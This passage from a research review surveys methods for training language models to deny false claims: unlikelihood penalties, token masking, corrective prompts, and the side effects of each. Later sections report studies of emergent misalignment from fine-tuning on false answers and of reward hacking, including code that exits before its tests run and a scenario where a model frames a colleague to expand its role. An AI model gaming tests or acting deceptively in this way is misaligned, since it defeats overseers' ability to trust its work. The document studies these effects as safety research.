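If the model gives a word probability p, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.36 for p = 0.3 and 0.01 for p = 0.01. The slope of the penalty with respect to the word's score, before the model converts it into a probability, equals p, so training pushes the word down 30 times as hard at 0.3 as at 0.01. Training therefore pushes hard against claims that the model gives a high probability and leaves unlikely ones almost unchanged. The penalty doesn't specify a replacement, so most of the lost probability goes to other words that were already likely.

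Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues used this penalty in *Understanding by Understanding Not* to teach BERT about negation. They wrote rules that automatically negated sentences from Wikipedia, and a native speaker judged 94 of 100 results correct. BERT then received pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___" and was penalized for predicting "soul". Without the first sentence, nothing would establish that the negated sentence is false, and the training could penalize a correct word.

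For other examples, the researchers repeated the affirmative sentence and trained the model to keep its original predictions. They did the same with ordinary Wikipedia text. They then tested the model on LAMA, the fill-in-the-gap collection, and on its negated version. The table shows percentages averaged over LAMA's four parts. An error means the model's top word was the answer the negation rules out.

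| Model | Errors on negated sentences | Correct on affirmative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| Trained only to keep its predictions | 8.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained with the unlikelihood penalty | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| Same, without the opening sentence | 8.1 | 17.3 |
| Larger BERT | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Larger BERT with the penalty | 9.5 | 19.1 |
| Same, at ten times the learning rate | 7.7 | 15.7 |

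In the smaller BERT, the penalty more than halved the errors without hurting performance on affirmative sentences. For "iOS is not developed by ___", "Apple" dropped from first place to third, behind "Microsoft" and "Google". Without the opening sentence, the model did no better than one trained without the penalty. The larger BERT improved only at a learning rate that also damaged its recall of true facts, although the researchers say further tuning might help.

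A model can avoid the wrong word without learning much about the fact. Asked to complete "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", the trained BERT suggested "vain", "error" and "doubt". On a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 74.5% on sentences with negation, compared with 65.5% for ordinary BERT. On two much larger sets, its advantage was less than two points, perhaps because fine-tuning on so many examples had erased what it had learned earlier.

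This experiment taught BERT what to do after "not" when the affirmative sentence is true. To teach a model that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, a developer would have to penalise "English" in the affirmative sentence "Her mother tongue is English". The 2021 study didn't test this.

Researchers have since used the penalty for other purposes. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) applied it to translation models that tended to write in the wrong language and cited work that used it to make chatbots more consistent.

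### Leaving the claim out of the loss

A gentler option is to avoid training the model to produce the claim's words. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents SLUNG, a method that marks risky tokens in a text. For an ordinary token, the loss is the usual −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. For a marked token, the loss is zero in the masked version and −log(1 − p) in the unlikelihood version. In both versions, the model still reads the marked tokens and uses them to predict the words that follow.

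They first tested the method on toxic language. They continued training OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. Both versions produced less toxic text than a model trained ordinarily on the same documents, yet a probe that separated toxic from harmless comments worked better on their activations.

The second test is closer to teaching facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers about invented authors and marked the authors' names as risky. They then asked the model about these authors.

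| Training | Answers containing an author's name (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Masked names | 4.1 | 20.8 |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5 | 22.3 |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. After masked training, the model had learned much of the content, but it had not learned to write the name. It wrote "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit" instead, although nothing had penalised the name.

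Neither test involved a denied claim, but the results suggest both a use and a danger. If "English" is masked in the sentence "Some say her mother tongue was English, which is wrong", the model has to use the claim it has just read to predict "which is wrong", so it may learn to recognise the claim as false. In "It is wrong that her mother tongue was English", the model predicts "wrong" before it has read the claim. With masking, a denial should therefore work better after the claim than before it.

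The model may learn anything the developer forgets to mask. In a document that affirms a claim under a disclaimer, nearly every sentence supports the claim. If the developer masks only "English", the model still trains on mentions of a childhood in London and English-speaking parents. It could then imply the claim without using the masked word, just as the model in the experiment described authors it didn't name. A model that avoids "English" altogether would also be less able to deny the claim explicitly, since a good denial often has to contain the word.

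### Keeping the correction in the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and supply the correction each time, in a standing instruction or in a document that a search system retrieves. This is quick and easy to reverse, but the wording matters. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and kept the one that worked best. That prompt worked better than pasting in the description of the false world, or adding eight sample exchanges that asserted the claim and twelve truthful ones on other subjects.

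Models given a false claim in a prompt often went back to what they had learned in training when pressed to reconsider. If a developer uses a prompt to correct a false belief, the same tendency would bring the false belief back. Such pressure should do less harm if the model already disbelieves the claim.

Combining a prompt with training doesn't reliably solve this. When Slocum and colleagues added the prompt to models trained on documents, belief rose slightly for some kinds of claim but fell significantly for the most far-fetched ones. The prompt's emphasis on such implausible claims may have acted as a cue that they were false, though the experiment doesn't establish why belief fell.

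A general warning about negation helps even less. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, asked five models whether sentences from García-Ferrero and colleagues' test set were true, and added short instructions, such as one to pay attention to words like "not" and "never". On negated sentences that pair mismatched terms, such as bills and human bodies, this instruction raised Granite 3.0 2B's accuracy from 7.2% to 32.4%, but its accuracy over all sentences rose only from 57.8% to 60.3%. Qwen2.5-14B gained 10.7 points on the same kind of sentence but lost 0.6 points overall, so it must have done worse on others. Moving a second warning to the other side of the question changed the Qwen1.5 models' accuracy by about two points, lowering it for the smaller model and raising it for the larger one.

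These models were small, and current ones may follow such warnings more reliably. A retrieved denial also fails if the search misses it or also returns text that affirms the claim. No one seems to have independently tested how well a retrieved denial works when other documents contradict it.

### When a model has to deny what it believes

Methods that change a model's weights can have side effects, particularly if the model believes the claim it is trained to deny. *Knowingly Wrong* studied one of these, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Earlier work had mostly found this after training on harmful material such as bad medical advice, whereas *Knowingly Wrong* used false answers with no harmful content.

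The wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports had five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the worst said it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the arithmetic answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

The researchers then turned to single facts, which are closer to the corrections a developer might want to make. They started with 20 and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B already believed firmly. For each fact, they had the model answer 120 questions, from quiz questions to requests for travel plans, under three prompts. The instructed-false prompt told the model to assert a false claim, the immersive-false prompt described a world where the claim was true and told the model that it knew this, and a control prompt asked for the true answer. The researchers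 removed the prompts before fine-tuning. One of the false claims, that Germany's Cannabis Act had failed in parliament and never become law, was close to a denial, since the act took effect in 2024.

On one set of test questions, the instructed-false models gave more misaligned answers than the immersive-false ones for all 12 facts. On a second set, they did so for 11 facts and tied on the other, a claim about mitochondria. The gap was largest for claims about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and close to zero for three others, including one about a Nobel Prize.

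To find out why, the researchers used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A value near zero or below means that the false claim has largely taken the place of the true one. Most immersive-false models fell below zero. Misalignment rose with surviving belief in both versions, with a correlation of 0.96 for instructed-false and 0.80 for immersive-false models, leaving out Pluto as an exception. Even at the same level of surviving belief, the immersive-false models were less misaligned.

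The researchers conclude that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true seems to cause the misalignment. The evidence fits, but the two sets of answers came from different prompts and may have differed in other ways. A simple classifier could tell them apart by their words with 89.3% accuracy, but with only 59.6% accuracy on a fact it hadn't seen, so it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact. A subtler difference in tone could remain, because one prompt told the model to be wrong and the other told it that it was right.

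The result suggests that explaining a correction to a model works better than ordering the model to repeat it. A model that learns only to answer "No, that's false" about something it believes is much like the instructed-false models. Documents that explain why the claim is false, and what is true instead, are more like the immersive version. But *Knowingly Wrong* did not test training on documents or DPO, and all of its corrections replaced truths with falsehoods. Replacing a mistaken belief with the truth might cause less conflict, if the model's other knowledge supports the correction.

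This misalignment would be hard to detect by inspecting the training data. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for unsafe content, flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact set, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged about 1%. The screening did not show which data would cause more misalignment, so a developer has to test the trained model on unrelated questions as well as on the corrected fact.

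### When an older association survives

A model can pass every test of a new belief and still learn from later training as though it held the old one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing it. For example, a model can write a program that exits before its tests run, and so appears to pass. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning, where they train on rewards for their own outputs, can become misaligned more broadly. One likely reason is that their earlier training text associates reward hacking with bad behaviour.

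Jose and Stastny tried to break this association in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens). The documents presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find and repair flaws, in effect denying that it is a sign of misalignment. After training, the model described reward hacking favourably, continued to do so when challenged, and endorsed its own outputs that exploited the tests.

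Next, they trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. They measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging ten scores, including one from a scenario where the model, acting as a trading assistant, could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. The synthetic documents made misalignment worse. Across separate runs, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

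An inoculation prompt used during the coding training, which said that reward hacking was acceptable, prevented most of the misalignment in models that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. The same message failed when the model had learned it from documents beforehand.

Documents could still influence later training when they created a new link between traits. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 19,000 documents which said that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After this copy learned to cheat, it cited consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

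Jose and Stastny suggest that the first set of documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, even though the documents denied it. A sentence saying "not English" might similarly tie English to Darrieux's name. They don't test this directly, and other explanations are possible. The 200 million tokens were few compared with the model's original training, and the documents also raised misalignment in one test before the coding training began. The study covers one model and one set of coding problems, with four or five runs for each condition.

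The results concern an attitude towards a behaviour, and a fact about an actress's mother tongue may be easier to change. Still, they show that the usual tests of denial are incomplete, because all of them take place straight after training. A developer could train the model further on related material that doesn't mention the claim, then ask the same questions again.

### Denying nearby truths

A method that makes a denial hold may also lead the model to deny related claims that are true. A model trained to deny that Darrieux's mother tongue was English might start to deny that she acted in English-language films, or that other actresses grew up speaking English. There seems to be little direct evidence on this. The clearest warning comes from García-Ferrero and colleagues, whose model, trained only on negated sentences, mislabelled nearly all the affirmative ones.

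Penalizing words poses a similar risk. Wang and colleagues measured their models' perplexity on harmless Reddit text, where lower perplexity means better predictions. Masking gave 17.14, about the same as training only on harmless Reddit sentences (17.19), while the unlikelihood version gave 17.91. Penalizing toxic words had apparently made the model worse at predicting harmless text of the same kind. Extending the penalty to sentences that were only possibly toxic reduced performance slightly further.

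To measure this for a denial, an experimenter would need three groups of true statements: other facts about Darrieux, facts about other people whose mother tongue is English, and unrelated facts. If the model starts to reject the first group, the denial has spread to the subject. If it rejects the second, the denial has spread to the word "English". Rejecting more of the third group would point to a general bias towards answering "no".
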